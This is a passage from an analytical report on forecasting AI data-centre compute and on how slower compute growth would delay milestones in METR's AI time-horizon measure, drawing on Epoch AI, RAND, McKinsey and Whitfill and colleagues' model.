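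Compute forecasts often share inputs. The Europe 2031 forecast takes its starting value from Epoch AI and its 2030 value from the AI Futures Project, so the three can't confirm one another. Epoch AI calculates OpenAI's computing power partly from the mix of chips that Nvidia sells, so an error in that mix would affect both OpenAI's total and the world's. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives an official American estimate that uses input data from Omdia, S&P Global and IDC, so comparing it with S&P Global's own forecast would be a weak test.

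Some published forecasts already combine the two sides. A presentation by Schaubroeck (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, includes McKinsey's estimate of about 220 GW for the computing equipment in all data centres in 2030, with scenarios from 170 to 300 GW. AI accounts for about 70% of the estimate, or roughly 200 GW once cooling and other overheads are added, which is a third less than the 300 GW above. McKinsey started from chip shipments and adjusted the result with data on demand, so its estimate can't serve as a separate check of either side.

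Two forecasts can also match in a single year by accident. The research organisation RAND projected up to 327 GW for AI data centres in 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which is close to the 300 GW figure. But RAND projected 68 GW for 2027, a level the reconstruction reaches around the end of 2026. RAND's path starts lower and grows faster, so the two happen to meet near 2030 and would separate again afterwards.

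### How an error passes into later conclusions

Forecasts of compute often serve as inputs to other conclusions. Juijn and colleagues use theirs to calculate Europe's share of the world total, so an error in that total changes how much Europe would have to build to reach the 15% that the scenario recommends. If the world total is 373 GW, building 21 GW gives Europe 5.6%, and it would need 56 GW to reach 15%. If the total is 250 GW, the same 21 GW gives Europe 8.4%, and it would need 38 GW.

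Forecasts of what AI systems can do are more sensitive, because errors in growth accumulate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

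The model has three steps. First, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E, while new ideas may become harder to find. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of A is then a fixed multiple, λ/β, of the growth rate of E. Third, training and experiments receive constant shares of a developer's research compute. Together these give

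growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Growth is measured on a log scale, so a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year halves the rate and lengthens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14. A milestone eight doublings away would then arrive 56 months later than at the original rate. An error in the level of compute matters much less. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and with λ/β near 0.95 the whole multiplier is about 0.9. A 20% lower level of compute at every date would then delay each milestone by only about two months.

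The result requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope seemed to flatten slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, rising from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

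They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast through 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, systems can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the extrapolated trend. They reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than under the extrapolated trend. The delay is longer at 80% because systems reach that reliability later, so more of the remaining doublings fall in the period of slower compute growth.

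The model assumes that compute for experiments limits progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, don't help. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the improved systems do even better research, and progress speeds up without more chips. Including human researchers as an input changes the result only a little, with halved compute growth reducing the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version still assumes that staff grows at an ordinary pace. If AI systems could replace researchers in large numbers, the delay could be much shorter or disappear, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only up to that point.

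OpenAI's later plans don't yet test the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the company expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, a little below the recent 3x. The projection used by Whitfill and colleagues also has rapid growth until about 2028, so spending in 2029 and 2030 will be a better test.

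Newer task-length data fit the model less well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate the multiplier of 0.9 implies a doubling time of about seven months. Something besides compute growth, perhaps better training methods, seems to have sped up progress.

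This affects the dates more than the structure of the model. METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A horizon of one work month, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away. Systems would reach it by spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by spring 2027 if it doubles every four. Both dates come before most of the projected slowdown, so 2033 now looks too late for 50% reliability. A slowdown could still delay the 80% milestone. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

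### Which method suits which horizon

Orders, company disclosures and projects under construction are the best guide for the next year, because suppliers have already committed most of the components. A buyer can't obtain much more than suppliers planned to make. A trend fitted to recent sales is a useful check, because lists of projects miss quick expansions like the one at Colossus 2.

A supply-chain model is most useful for forecasts about one to three years ahead, because much of the capacity for those years already exists or is under construction. The model should still include demand and allow capacity to expand.

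From three to about seven years ahead, suppliers can build new fabs and power plants, and a mechanistic model with assumed growth rates is about as uncertain as a fitted trend. Both are worth making, with wide ranges, and the mechanistic model is mainly useful for finding ceilings such as the output of EUV machines. When the two differ widely, as they do by a factor of six for 2031, the reader should ask which assumption causes the difference and how soon data could test it.

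Beyond that, neither trend extrapolation nor a mechanistic model gives a useful central estimate. A forecaster can still calculate the electricity, money and machines that a given amount of compute would require, and describe separate scenarios for whether anyone would supply them.
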